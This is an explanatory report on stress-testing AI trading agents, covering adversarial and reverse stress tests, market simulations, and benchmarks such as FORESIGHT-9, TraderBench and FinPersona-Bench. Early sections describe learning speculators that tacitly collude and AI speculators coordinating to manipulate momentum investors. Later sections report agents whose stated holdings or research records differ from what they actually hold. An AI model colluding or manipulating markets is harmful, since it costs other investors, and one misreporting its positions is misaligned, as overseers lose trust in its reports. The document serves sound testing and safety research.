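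Spreading clients across ten AI providers instead of a few had almost no effect on market-wide selling, because differences of opinion mostly move money from one share to another, while the shared selling rules take money out of the market. Having several providers helped only when one of them went wrong. A false signal to a provider with 80% of the agents lowered the market by about 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the same signal went to one of ten equal providers.

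The sizes depend heavily on Kohli's assumptions. The simulation uses the square-root law with a Y of 1, twice the value that Nigmatulin and colleagues give for real markets, and halving it would roughly halve the agents' direct effect on prices. It has no bargain hunters to buy when the agents sell, and its agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models. The recorded falls already include selling by real funds with similar rules. A 10% share of the market is far beyond present use. Robinhood's agentic accounts held about $250 million in October 2026.

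### AI speculators that learn to hold back

Agents that learn from experience can also harm a market by trading too little. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which speculators trained by reinforcement learning earned more than they would under competition. They did this by reacting too weakly to their private information, without communicating or being told to cooperate.

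A simplified example shows why holding back is profitable. Two speculators know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy. If both pay the final price, their profits are as follows.

| | First buys | Second buys | Price rise | First's profit | Second's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | 3,333 | $6.67 | $11,111 | $11,111 |
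| Both hold back | 2,500 | 2,500 | $5.00 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Only the second holds back | 3,750 | 2,500 | $6.25 | $14,063 | $9,375 |

The first speculator can gain $1,563 by competing for one round while the second holds back. If the second then competes in every later round, the first earns $1,389 less per round than if both had kept holding back. An agent that gives enough weight to future rewards will therefore hold back. When both hold back, the price rises by only $5 instead of the $10 it should, so other investors learn less from it.

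The survey identifies two ways this happens. One is the threat of punishment, as in the example, which works only when prices aren't too efficient and the speculators' information advantage isn't too large. The other is a shared learning error, which the survey calls "artificial stupidity" and which persists even in efficient markets. For instance, if bold trades happen to lose money early in training, all the agents may give them up and never discover that such trades are profitable on average.

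The harm also depends on how much information costs. In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), similar behaviour made prices less efficient when information was cheap but more efficient when it was expensive, partly because informed traders then did more of the trading. These effects require at least two agents learning in the same market, so a developer who tests one agent against traders with fixed rules won't see them.

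Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports newer research by Dou and Goldstein showing how informed AI speculators could also coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise. The speculators could push the price up by buying first, wait for the rise to attract these investors, and then sell to them.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a related result for exchanges where a formula sets the price, as on many cryptocurrency platforms. Learning agents can learn to amplify trend-followers' trades instead of opposing them. The paper also calculates a level of stress beyond which market makers withdraw. They return only after stress has fallen well below that level, so a test that ends when the selling stops would miss the danger that remains while they are absent.

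## How are the conditions that break an agent found?

A tester with a simulated market can run an agent through random days until it fails, but this seldom turns up a rare failure. If an agent fails on a share p of all days, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 days, a test of 1,000 one-day runs has a 1% chance of showing it, and a 95% chance requires about 300,000 runs. A language-model agent that decides once a minute and takes three seconds per decision would need about 20 minutes to trade one day. Running 300,000 days one after another would take 11 years.

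Many failures also need several events in the right order. If an agent fails only after six bad minutes in a row, and each has a 10% chance, random sampling produces the sequence about once in a million attempts. A search can find it in fewer attempts by saving partial runs of bad minutes and extending them.

### The worst path within a budget

The search is an optimisation problem. Out of all scenarios x, the adversary looks for the one that solves

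maximise L(x), subject to C(x) ≤ B

L is the agent's loss, C measures how implausible the scenario is, and B is the budget, the most implausibility the tester will accept.

For example, a simple momentum agent might own one share after a day when the price rose and be short one share otherwise. In the recorded data, the price starts at $100 and rises by $1, $3, $1 and $4 over four days. The price also rose the day before, so the agent owns the share throughout and makes $9. The adversary may alter each day's move, with a penalty equal to the sum of the squared alterations. Lowering one move by $2 gives a penalty of 4, as does lowering all four by $1.

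| Budget | Worst path (daily moves) | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1, +3, +1, +4 | +$9 |
| 0.25 | +0.75, +2.75, +0.75, +3.75 | +$8 |
| 1 | +1, +3, 0, +4 | $0 |
| 2 | 0, +3, 0, +4 | −$7 |
| 4 | 0, +4, 0, +5 | −$9 |
| 16 | −1, +5, −1, +6 | −$13 |

With a very small budget, the adversary can only reduce each rise slightly. With a budget of 1, it can cancel the third day's rise, which makes the agent go short just before the largest one. With a budget of 2, it cancels both small rises, and the agent is short on both good days. A larger budget only makes the moves bigger.

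The loss comes abruptly as the budget grows. The agent still makes $7.10 at a budget of 0.9, so a tester who stopped there would have little warning of what happens at 1. The price still ends at $109 in the last two rows, so these worst paths don't resemble a crash. The agent would profit from a steady crash because it would be short from the second day on.

The budget can also express likelihood. If the alterations were drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1, a path with cost C would be e^(−C/2) times as likely as the recorded one. The path that loses $7 would be 37% as likely as the recorded one, and the path that loses $13 would be 0.03% as likely.

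### Working backwards from a loss

This agent is simple enough to solve by hand. For most agents, the simplest method is random search, which draws many scenarios and keeps the worst. It is slow, but if the draws follow the simulator's own probabilities, it also estimates how often the agent fails. A directed search can't estimate this because it favors bad scenarios.

In reverse stress testing, the tester chooses a loss first and then looks for the most likely scenario that causes it. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) explains that the starting point can be a portfolio loss or a maximum drawdown. For the momentum agent, a tester who started from a loss of $7 would find the path with a cost of 2. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) notes that the method ranges from written narratives to full mathematical models.

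Suppose an agent holds $100,000 in each of two stocks whose daily moves are independent and follow bell curves, with volatilities of 2% and 1%. The most likely way to lose $5,000 in a day is a 4% fall in the first stock and a 1% fall in the second. That is about four times as likely as a 2.5% fall in both.

The answer is only as reliable as the probabilities it is based on. If these come from a generator, severe scenarios must have the same order of likelihood in the generator as in the real market, a condition that *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence* (2026) examines. Matching each risk factor's distribution separately isn't enough. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) tested a generator that had the right distribution for every risk factor but joined them with a bell-curve model. None of its 100,000 samples reached a loss that should occur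 once in 1,000.

Deo's own method stretches recorded data. It multiplies the largest risk factor in each observation by a number s and the smaller ones by less, so that the mix of causes stays roughly the same. With s = 2, an observation with factors of 9 and 1 becomes one with 18 and 1.23. A data set of 1,000 observations contains about one once-in-1,000 loss, and the method sets s high enough that about 50 stretched observations reach that level. The results were close to the true values in simulated networks of insurers and banks. But the theory assumes that risk factors have lighter tails than the power law that real stock returns roughly follow. Stretching old losses also can't reveal a new cause of loss.

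Reverse stress testing usually treats the portfolio as fixed. A trading agent changes its portfolio as the scenario unfolds, so the tester has to run the agent inside the search.

### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers developed a way to do this for aircraft and later applied it to cars. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe an algorithm that chooses the disturbances at every step of a simulation, such as a pilot's next turn, and looks for the most likely route to a failure:

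maximise p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T), subject to the run ending in failure

Here p(x) is the probability of each disturbance. The search needs no access to the tested system's code. It learns from a reward that has three parts:

- at each step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability
- at the end of a run that fails, a fixed bonus, which can be zero
- at the end of a run that doesn't fail, a penalty for how far it was from failing

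Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure has the highest total, provided the penalty is large enough. The table applies this to an invented trading agent that fails at a drawdown of 15%. The penalty is the number of percentage points by which the drawdown falls short of 15%, multiplied by a weight.

| Three-step scenario | Probability of each step | Drawdown | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 100 |
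|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 50%, 50%, 50% | 12% | −5.1 | −302.1 |
| Gradual slide | 10%, 10%, 10% | 16% | −6.9 | −6.9 |
| Sudden drop | 50%, 50%, 0.1% | 16% | −8.3 | −8.3 |

With a weight of 1, the search would select the ordinary day and find no failure, but with a weight of 100 it finds the gradual slide, which is four times as likely as the sudden drop.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbances and spends most of its time on branches that have scored well, while still trying those it has explored less. In 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the search found 18 near-collisions, while random sampling found none in the same computing time.

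In a test with three aircraft, the system told all three to climb at the same rate, which brought them closer together without separating them in height. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and the older system side by side and searched for scenarios in which only one of them failed. Among 27,000 paths, they found 28 in which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 in which only the older system did. A developer could use the same method to find where a new version of a trading agent does worse than the old one. The method also filters out scenarios that no agent could survive.

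If the search finds no failure, there may be none, or the search may have missed one. The basic reward also treats all failures alike, so a drawdown of 16% counts the same as one of 60%. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses a reward that weighs severity as well as likelihood, which would suit trading losses better. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

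These studies had a big advantage over anyone testing a trading agent. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of pilots' movements from a model based on radar data for the whole US airspace, but no comparable model exists for how a market behaves in a crisis.

### Adversaries that learn to trade against an agent

Tree search looks for one bad path from one starting point. Reinforcement learning instead trains an adversary whose policy responds to whatever the agent does, unlike the fixed price manipulations in *TraderBench* or the tampering with an agent's components tested in *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025).

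An early example is *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020), in which an adversary controlled a simple mathematical market where a market maker was learning to trade. Within set ranges, the adversary could change the price trend, how often orders arrived, and how quickly orders dried up as the market maker's prices moved away from the market price. The adversary learned to push the price down when the market maker held shares and up when it was short.

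In a later test without an adversary, the market maker trained this way made an average of 65.1 with a standard deviation of 6.7, compared with 67.0 and 12.0 for one trained in an unchanging market. An adversary that controlled only one of the two order settings brought no such benefit, because it only reduced trading. A simple penalty for holding large positions did almost as well as the adversary, with an average of 63.4 and a standard deviation of 6.8.

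In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) trained an adversary that could attack only by trading in the ABIDES simulator with a limited budget.

A trained adversary isn't necessarily a strong one. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), one market maker earned significantly more against an adversary than in a fixed market. Either the adversary had learned badly or the range of order flow and volatility it was allowed to use suited the market maker.

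### An adversary that controls the economy

*Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) combines a trained adversary with a generator. The adversary can affect prices only indirectly, by changing economic indicators such as interest rates, and the generator produces market data to match.

The generator is a GAN that builds on TimeGAN's design. Its inputs are recent market data, random noise and 46 indicators from the US Federal Reserve's economic database. Correlations between markets and the economy in the generated data differed from the real ones by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.46 for TimeGAN.

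The reason for altering the indicators is that official figures arrive late, so the true state of the economy is always somewhat different from the published one:

true indicators = published indicators + ε × adversary's change

The number ε limits the size of the change. The trader can buy, sell short or close its position, and the two play a game in which one's gain is the other's loss. If V is the trader's expected total reward, the solution is

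max over trading policies of (min over adversary policies of V)

The trader never sees the adversary's changes, so it infers them from the market, using a network that estimates several points in the distribution of likely market conditions. This inference is the Bayesian part of the framework. The trader and the adversary each train against an average of the other's past policies. If they trained only against the latest version, they could cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

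Xia and colleagues trained agents to trade nine exchange-traded funds on data up to 2017, used 2018 to 2020 for validation, and tested the agents on real prices from 2021 to 2024. The table gives annual return and largest drawdown. The middle column gives results with random noise in place of the adversary.

| Fund | Buy and hold | Random noise | Full framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial metals (DBB) | 0.0% / 35.1% | 13.0% / 24.2% | 26.0% / 11.0% |
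| Gold (GLD) | 4.8% / 21.0% | 7.8% / 15.5% | 9.0% / 8.3% |
| Natural gas (UNG) | −18.7% / 86.6% | 24.9% / 50.5% | 29.1% / 49.4% |
| Commodities (DBC) | 11.8% / 27.8% | 12.8% / 21.8% | 15.3% / 16.5% |
| S&P 500 (SPY) | 7.7% / 25.4% | 7.2% / 17.6% | 12.3% / 12.0% |
| Nasdaq-100 (QQQ) | 7.9% / 35.6% | 11.5% / 28.5% | 19.0% / 24.7% |
| Smaller US companies (IWM) | −3.3% / 33.1% | 15.3% / 27.6% | 17.3% / 24.9% |
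| Japanese yen (FXY) | −9.2% / 31.8% | 13.2% / 6.6% | 15.1% / 5.8% |
| British pound (FXB) | −3.1% / 25.0% | 2.7% / 16.9% | 5.1% / 7.6% |

The nine baselines included standard reinforcement learning, three other trading systems and several simpler adversarial methods. Compared with these and partial versions of the framework, the full version had the highest return on seven funds and the second-highest on gold and commodities. It had the smallest drawdown on five funds. On smaller US companies, its drawdown was 24.9%, against 19.6% for standard reinforcement learning.

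The comparison with random noise is the most informative because it isolates the adversary's contribution. The adversary improved both measures on all nine funds. Excluding the pound, it raised the annual return by 4.7 percentage points on average and reduced the largest drawdown by 5.0 points. The pound is excluded because its figures for random noise are identical to those of an unrelated baseline on all three measures in the paper, which looks like a copying error.

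Xia and colleagues report that the advantage over every baseline is statistically significant, but their significance test treats the funds as independent, even though three of the nine hold US shares. They also describe the results as evidence of how the agent copes with the pandemic, but the crash of March 2020 falls in the validation period, so the agent was tested only on the volatile markets that followed.

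Training against the adversary made the agents better, but the published figures don't show which economic conditions hurt them most. A stress test needs to identify those conditions. Even after the training, the agents had drawdowns above 15% on four of the funds.

### Conditions no market would produce

Given enough freedom, an adversary can defeat any agent. In the momentum example, a budget of 10,000 lets the adversary cause a loss of $205, on a path where a $100 share moves about $50 a day, always against the agent. A loss on such a path is not useful evidence about the agent. Lee and colleagues make the same point about cars, since an oncoming driver can always swerve across at the last moment.

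One approach is to limit how unlikely a scenario can be, as adaptive stress testing does through its reward. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that trade to offset the risk of an option or similar contract. It uses one budget to limit how far the adversary can change the probabilities of recorded paths, and another to limit how far it can move the paths themselves.

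Suppose nine of ten equally likely recorded days have no loss and the tenth has a loss of 10%, so the average loss is 1%. The first budget can cap the average squared change in the probabilities, each measured relative to its original size. A cap of 0.11 lets the adversary double the bad day's probability to 20%, which raises the average loss to 2%. The second budget then lets the adversary make each day slightly worse. In simulated markets that changed over time, training with both budgets gave the largest gains. The method's guarantee for the next period holds only if the market changes by no more than a set amount between periods, and a sudden crisis might well exceed that amount.

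A likelihood limit can also rule out real crises. If a scenario's improbability is measured by the sum of its squared moves, as under a bell curve, one move of 20 standard deviations counts as much as 100 moves of 2. The search is then more likely to find long runs of moderately bad days than a single jump like the crash of October 1987, even though the jump is far more likely than the run when returns have fat tails.

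Another answer is to keep every variable within its historical range, much as the scenario generator GRID does with its monthly changes. This is easy to explain and check, but it rules out new records and still lets the adversary combine values that have never occurred together. The formula in the Bayesian framework limits the size of the changes to the 46 indicators but doesn't by itself keep them consistent with one another. Limits on each step also do little to constrain the sequence. For example, Spooner and Savani's adversary could reverse the price trend from one moment to the next any number of times.

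The third answer is to have people review the results. Lee and colleagues reviewed their near-collisions and judged many to be very rare in real operations. In some, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. They noted that these cases were even rarer than their model implied, because it left out the earlier warnings that pilots receive. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) involves experts earlier, having them identify critical states to guide the search.

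Reviewers can check a few dozen scenarios, but they tend to judge plausibility by what has already happened. In April 2010, a reviewer might well have rejected a scenario like the flash crash that happened the next month. It seems safer to discard a scenario only if the reviewer can write down which market rule it breaks.

An adversary can also find faults in the simulator instead of the agent. If the simulated market exaggerates market impact, as all five neural generators in the LOB-Impact tests did, the search will tend toward scenarios where the agent trades heavily. Rerunning each failure in a different simulator would catch some of the failures caused by the simulator.

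### Why one adversary should not both train and test

An agent trained against an adversary learns the patterns in that adversary's paths. If a developer trained the momentum agent only on the worst path for a budget of 4, it would learn to do the opposite of momentum trading. It would make $9 on that path and get a perfect score if tested on it, but it would lose $9 on the recorded path.

Adversaries that keep learning reduce this problem but don't remove it. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained simulated walking robots against a single adversary that interfered with their movements. New adversaries could easily exploit the trained robots. Training against a population of adversaries made the robots more robust. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, found the same benefit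 in two simple games, where larger populations gave more protection. They measured robustness by how long a new adversary had to train before it could beat the agent.

That measure would work for trading agents too. The developer would freeze the agent after training, and a separate tester would train new adversaries against it from scratch, preferably with a different generator and control over different market conditions. The tester would report how long the search ran as well as what it found, because finding no failure in a million steps is much stronger evidence than finding none in a thousand. If the developer sees the failures and changes the agent, the next test needs new adversaries, just as repeated backtests on one data set become misleading.

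Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a good score can also mean the adversary was weak, so they tested their robots on separate tasks with altered friction and mass. A tester could also plant a known fault in a copy of the agent, such as a rule that doubles its position after three losses in a row, and check whether the adversary finds it.

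## What have AI agents done in altered and generated markets?

Most published tests of language-model agents use conditions that researchers chose in advance, without training an adversary to find the worst ones. They wrote stories about the future, altered recorded prices, or gave an agent false news and false records. Returns were a poor guide to how well the agents were working. Some agents that seemed robust had probably barely traded, and one kept making money for years after its research process had broken down.

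### Nine written futures

In *FORESIGHT-9*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a team of three AI agents write nine narrative scenarios for 2026 to 2035. One agent covered government policy, one covered the economy and markets, and the third was the chief analyst. Each proposed three scenarios, and the team scored every scenario for logic, plausibility and severity over three rounds of review.

The stories include a nuclear crisis, a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, a run on banks driven by algorithms, and a pandemic. Each story has four or five stages, most of which have an end date and target levels for shares, commodities, cryptocurrencies and bond yields. Software then draws a path from one target to the next:

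log price on day u = (1 − u/T) × log start + (u/T) × log end + σ × (B_u − (u/T) × B_T)

T is the length of the stage in days, σ is the daily volatility, and B is a random walk that starts at zero. The first two terms give a straight line. The last term adds noise, called a Brownian bridge, that returns to zero by the final day. Suppose an index falls from 100 to 70 over 100 days with a daily volatility of 1%. The straight line passes through 83.7 on day 50. If the random walk is at −6 that day and ends at 2, the noise is 0.01 × (−6 − 1), or −0.07, and the index stands at 78.0. The noise is zero on day 100, so the index ends at exactly 70.

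Anyone can check such a path against its story. But σ comes from the years before the scenarios begin, so the daily noise is no larger in a crisis than in those years. In one scenario, the stage that contains a 72-hour military strike lasts from December 2027 to May 2028. The noise in different markets also isn't fitted to how real markets move together, and the agents' trades don't affect prices. These scenarios can test how an agent allocates its money over several years, but they are a poor test of how it would handle a crash that takes minutes.

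The AI team estimated a 40–50% chance that the internet would split into rival blocs within ten years, and an 8–12% chance of a chain of nuclear proliferation. Luo and colleagues publish these figures but don't use them as probabilities, and no independent experts have validated the paths. If an agent loses money in two of the nine scenarios, that doesn't mean it has a two-in-nine chance of losing money in reality.

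### The historical winner did worst

The agents in these scenarios invest in 15 markets and search for factors, which are formulas that rank the markets by how attractive they look. One factor divides the price five days ago by the price fifteen days ago, to find markets that have been rising. Luo and colleagues tested two systems, FactorMiner and AlphaCrafter, each with a GPT-5.6 model and a DeepSeek V4 model. They ran each of these four agents in nine scenarios, for a total of 36 runs. The agents could change their holdings every ten trading days, but they couldn't hold cash, borrow or sell short.

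The researchers first froze each agent as it was in July 2026 and ran it on the 2020–2026 data it had learned from. Then they let it keep learning in each scenario. The table compares the agents with equal weighting, which puts one fifteenth of the money in each market and restores those proportions every ten trading days.

| | Annual return on past data | Median rank in scenarios | Average total return in scenarios | Scenarios in which it beat equal weighting |
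|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorMiner, DeepSeek | 21.6% | 4 | 29.7% | 0 of 9 |
| AlphaCrafter, GPT | 18.8% | 3 | 40.6% | 0 of 9 |
| FactorMiner, GPT | 17.2% | 1 | 77.8% | 4 of 9 |
| AlphaCrafter, DeepSeek | 16.1% | 2 | 49.4% | 1 of 9 |
| Equal weighting | 19.2% | not ranked | 70.2% | not applicable |

To compare the rankings, Luo and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With four agents it equals

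1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 10

In the table, the four agents' ranks change by 3, 1, 2 and 2 places. The squares of these changes add up to 18, which gives a Spearman rank correlation of −0.8. This is also the median of the nine correlations between the historical ranking and the ranking in each scenario.

The figure is weak evidence because only four agents were ranked, and a random ordering of four agents gives −0.8 or lower one time in six. When Luo and colleagues ranked the agents by Sharpe ratio instead of return, the median was −0.2 and the average about zero. Past performance was close to useless for choosing among these agents, but there is little evidence that better past performance predicted worse performance later.

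Equal weighting and a rule that put more money into less volatile markets each beat 31 of the 36 runs. But a portfolio of equal amounts bought at the start and never rebalanced returned only 22.0% on average and beat three runs.

The way the paths were built may explain much of that gap. Suppose one asset doubles and then falls back to its starting price while another doesn't move. An investor who puts $50 in each and does nothing ends with $100. An investor who rebalances at the peak has $75 in each and ends with $112.50. When noisy prices keep returning to a planned line, there are many chances to trade like this, and Luo and colleagues warn that their method may favour rebalancing. But the agents were also free to rebalance, and most of them earned less than the simple rule.

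Drawdowns exceeded 15% in 29 of the 36 runs, so most runs would have broken the limit in the hypothetical stress test described earlier. The worst drawdown was 53.8%, in the pandemic scenario. Since the rules kept the agents from moving into cash, these figures partly measure how hard the scenarios were.

### Agents that hardly trade

An agent can look robust because it does almost nothing. *TraderBench* tested twelve language models on recorded cryptocurrency prices and on three altered versions. One version had 2% random noise and false bursts of trading volume. Another had false breakouts, in which the price briefly passes a level that traders watch. The third had false signals aimed at common trading rules. Scores from 0 to 100 combine return, Sharpe ratio, share of winning trades and drawdown.

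| Model | Original prices | Noise | False breakouts | False signals | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 | 44.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 32.6 | 33.2 | 33.5 | 33.1 |

Seven of the twelve models, including the last two in the table, scored between 32.0 and 34.3 on every version. The paper suggests that they used a fixed strategy, probably trading very little or buying once and holding. It doesn't report how often they traded, but their combined scores are within one point of each other. That would be surprising if they had traded actively, because the models come from four companies and vary greatly in size.

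The paper's abstract gives the count as 8 of 13 models, while the body gives 7 of 12. The extra model is probably Qwen3-32B with extended thinking, which the body treats as a variant. Extended thinking raised Qwen3-32B's combined score by only 0.3 points, but the model barely trades, so it has little to gain from thinking longer.

Gemma3-27B lost 28.5 points when the prices were noisy but still had the best combined score, because the score on the original prices makes up 40% of the total. A developer who looked only at the combined score would pick the model that coped worst with noise. GPT-4o scored higher on two of the manipulated versions than on the original. Each model had only one run on six tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

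A model that rarely trades in a test may trade much more when the same news is presented differently. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, put five agents from each of three model families into simulated markets and changed only how they presented a company's announcement. When the announcement included explanatory text about layoffs, the agents using Mistral's model traded at 74.7% of their opportunities, compared with 14.0% without it. A stress test that used only the version without this text could have classed these agents as nearly inactive.

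### Keeping to an investment mandate

*FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep to a mandate, meaning the client's instructions about goals and risk. It used three artificial markets, each with one share and 200 trading days. In the calm market, the price stays close to the share's true value. In the crash, the value declines and the price then drops about 8% below it. In the bubble, the price climbs far above the value. The researchers know the true value because their software generates it, but the agents see only the price and indicators such as trading volume and a news score.

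Eighteen models traded in each market with a cautious, a balanced and a growth-seeking profile, for which the researchers set target cash shares of 100%, 50% and 20%, respectively. In half the runs, the mandate was only in the agent's standing instructions. In the other half, the software also repeated the mandate's main points after each day's data.

| Market | Measure | Standing instructions only | Repeated daily |
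|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Average distance from target cash share | 39.1 points | 34.2 points |
| Crash | Largest drawdown | 26.2% | 22.9% |
| Bubble | Decisions consistent with the true value | 85.9% | 78.4% |

Repetition helped in the first two markets but did harm in the third. In the calm market, it brought cautious agents closer to their target with 17 of the 18 models, but moved growth-seeking agents further from theirs with 16. The growth reminder ended with "CHASE THE BIG WINS", which probably explains why those agents traded more.

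Safder and colleagues conclude that a mandate loses influence as an agent accumulates information. Their description of the basic agent makes this doubtful, because that agent has no memory and decides each day from the same instructions and that day's data, so it can't gradually forget its mandate. Repeating the same small decision every day would also produce a drift. An agent that spends 1% of its remaining cash on shares each day has about 13% of its starting cash left after 200 days.

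The evidence from the crash has a similar problem. The gap in drawdown between the two versions of the agent was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the run as in the first. But the price didn't start to fall sharply until day 81, after the first quarter had ended, so the gap would probably have grown anyway.

The drawdowns are also questionable. The published formula calculates an account's value from the fraction currently held in cash and the change in the stock's price since the first day, regardless of what the agent paid. Suppose the stock has fallen from $100 to $80, and an agent with $10,000 in cash spends it all on the stock. Its account is still worth $10,000, but the formula gives $8,000, a drawdown of 20%. If the software follows the formula, an agent that buys after the price has fallen appears to have lost money.

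With the cautious profile, Claude Sonnet 4.6 held only about 10% of its money in cash in the calm market, against a target of 100%. Its instructions were about security and protecting the principal, and did not include holding only cash. In a smaller experiment, Safder and colleagues replaced the personality description with a numerical target, and all three models they tried kept to the cautious target perfectly. The vague mandate may have been more at fault than the models.

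### False news and false records

Yan and colleagues tampered with one part of an agent at a time while replaying a month of trading in about 100 Nasdaq stocks. They tested an adaptive agent, which chooses its own tools and steps, and a procedural agent, which follows fixed stages. False news reduced the adaptive agent's profit and left it with large bets on individual stocks. The procedural agent kept its money more widely spread.

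False account records did much more damage. In one experiment, the adaptive agent's records always showed that it held none of a certain share, so it kept buying. The share was rising, and the agent earned more than it had without the fault but took more risk. A developer comparing only returns would have preferred the faulty version. The procedural agent's records always showed a holding, so it kept selling, built up a huge short position in a rising market and lost most of its money.

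After Yan and colleagues faked a crash and a rebound, the adaptive agent sold all its Apple shares, but the next day it reasoned as if it still owned them. A tester can catch this error by comparing the holdings an agent mentions with the exchange's record at every step.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the replay included no fees and covered only one month. Even without tampering, the procedural agent's volatility was 9.3% in one comparison and 5.7% in another, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

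News can also make many agents sell at once. In a simulated market in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a single headline led 200 language-model agents to crash the market in 87–93% of runs when each sold in one order. When each agent split its sale into two orders, the market crashed in 13–17% of runs, and with four orders it never crashed. With 400 agents, it crashed in every run, whether they used two orders or four. Having the agents decide on separate schedules reduced crashes to 13% of runs with 400 agents, but the market still crashed in 97% of runs with 600. A safeguard that works for a broker with 200 agents may therefore fail as the broker gains customers.

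### When the decision process stops working

In the Hormuz blockade scenario of FORESIGHT-9, AlphaCrafter with DeepSeek gained 86.3%, its best result across the nine scenarios. The agent's research had broken down long before the end. It kept deleting factors that no longer met its quality standard until none were left. Its records still listed three factors, which came from a backup list last updated in 2031. The software saved another list in a folder that the trading component never read.

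The agent made money because of an unrelated rule that capped each market at 22% of the portfolio. The software applied the cap in a way that turned the holdings into equal shares of all 15 markets. Equal weighting, which needs no research, earned 93.2% in that scenario, slightly more than the agent did.

FactorMiner with DeepSeek, which performed best on past data, added no factors in any of the nine scenarios. Although it was designed to keep learning, it used the same eight formulas for more than nine years.

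To detect such failures, Luo and colleagues record the factors in use, the portfolio the agent reports and the portfolio it actually holds. They measure the gap between the two portfolios as

D = sum of |reported share − actual share| over all markets

If an agent reports 60% gold and 40% copper but holds half of each, D is 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2. Rounding and price changes can cause small gaps, but a large, persistent gap means the agent's account of its own trading is wrong.

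A good result can also come from a safeguard outside the agent. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) describes TradeArena, a test system with a separate risk layer that reduces any position above set limits. In a test with 51 US stocks, GPT-5.5 repeatedly tried to put 160% of the account's value into two classes of Alphabet shares, whose prices move almost identically. The risk layer cut this to less than 10%.

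In a replay of the 2022 fall in technology shares, GPT-5.5 lost 2.7% whether it received true risk reports, false ones or none. The risk layer removed more than 90% of the model's intended exposure each time, so the model's choices hardly affected the outcome. To learn what an agent would do if the risk layer failed, a tester has to record the agent's orders before the risk layer changes them.

Xue also tested whether risk reports help agents trade, using 52 weekly decisions about the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost less with true reports than with none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 lost more. But Gemini lost 30.8% with true reports in this experiment and 19.9% in another that seems to have had the same conditions. That difference is larger than most of the effects the first experiment was meant to measure.

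Xue also gave three of the models a false report of severe risk. All three took smaller positions, and two lost 8 to 9 percentage points more than they did with true reports. Stress tests for agents that rely this heavily on risk reports need to include false ones.

### Warning signs before a loss

Xue makes a more ambitious claim, that an agent's written plans become less varied before it loses money. Xue converted each plan into a list of numbers and measured the plans' effective rank, roughly the number of independent ways in which they differ. A common formula is

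effective rank = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

where p is the share of the variation in each direction. If the plans vary equally in four directions, the effective rank is 4. If one direction accounts for 70% of the variation and three others for 10% each, it is about 2.6.

Across eight runs, Xue marked 80 points of failure. In 97.5% of cases, the plans from the four steps before the failure were less varied than ordinary plans. If this result holds up, a developer could use a drop in variety as a warning before the money is lost.

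The comparison may be unfair, however, because four plans can differ from their average in at most three directions, while several dozen ordinary plans can differ in many more. Unless the measure corrects for this, the four plans before almost any event would look less varied. Xue also picked the failures after they had happened, so the 97.5% figure doesn't measure how often false alarms would occur.

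The direction of this change also depends on the model. When Xue asked the models for portfolio weights without explanations, the weights became less varied before failures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Written explanations can sound competent and still mislead. In separate tasks about options, models in *TraderBench* scored 80 to 93 out of 100 on calculating profits and losses, but only 18 to 53 on the "Greeks", which measure how an option's value responds to changes in the market. Suppose an agent's options gain $50 for each $1 rise in the share price. It has to sell 50 shares short to cancel that risk. If it calculates $30 instead, it sells 30 shares short and reports that the position is hedged, although it still has the same risk as owning 20 shares.

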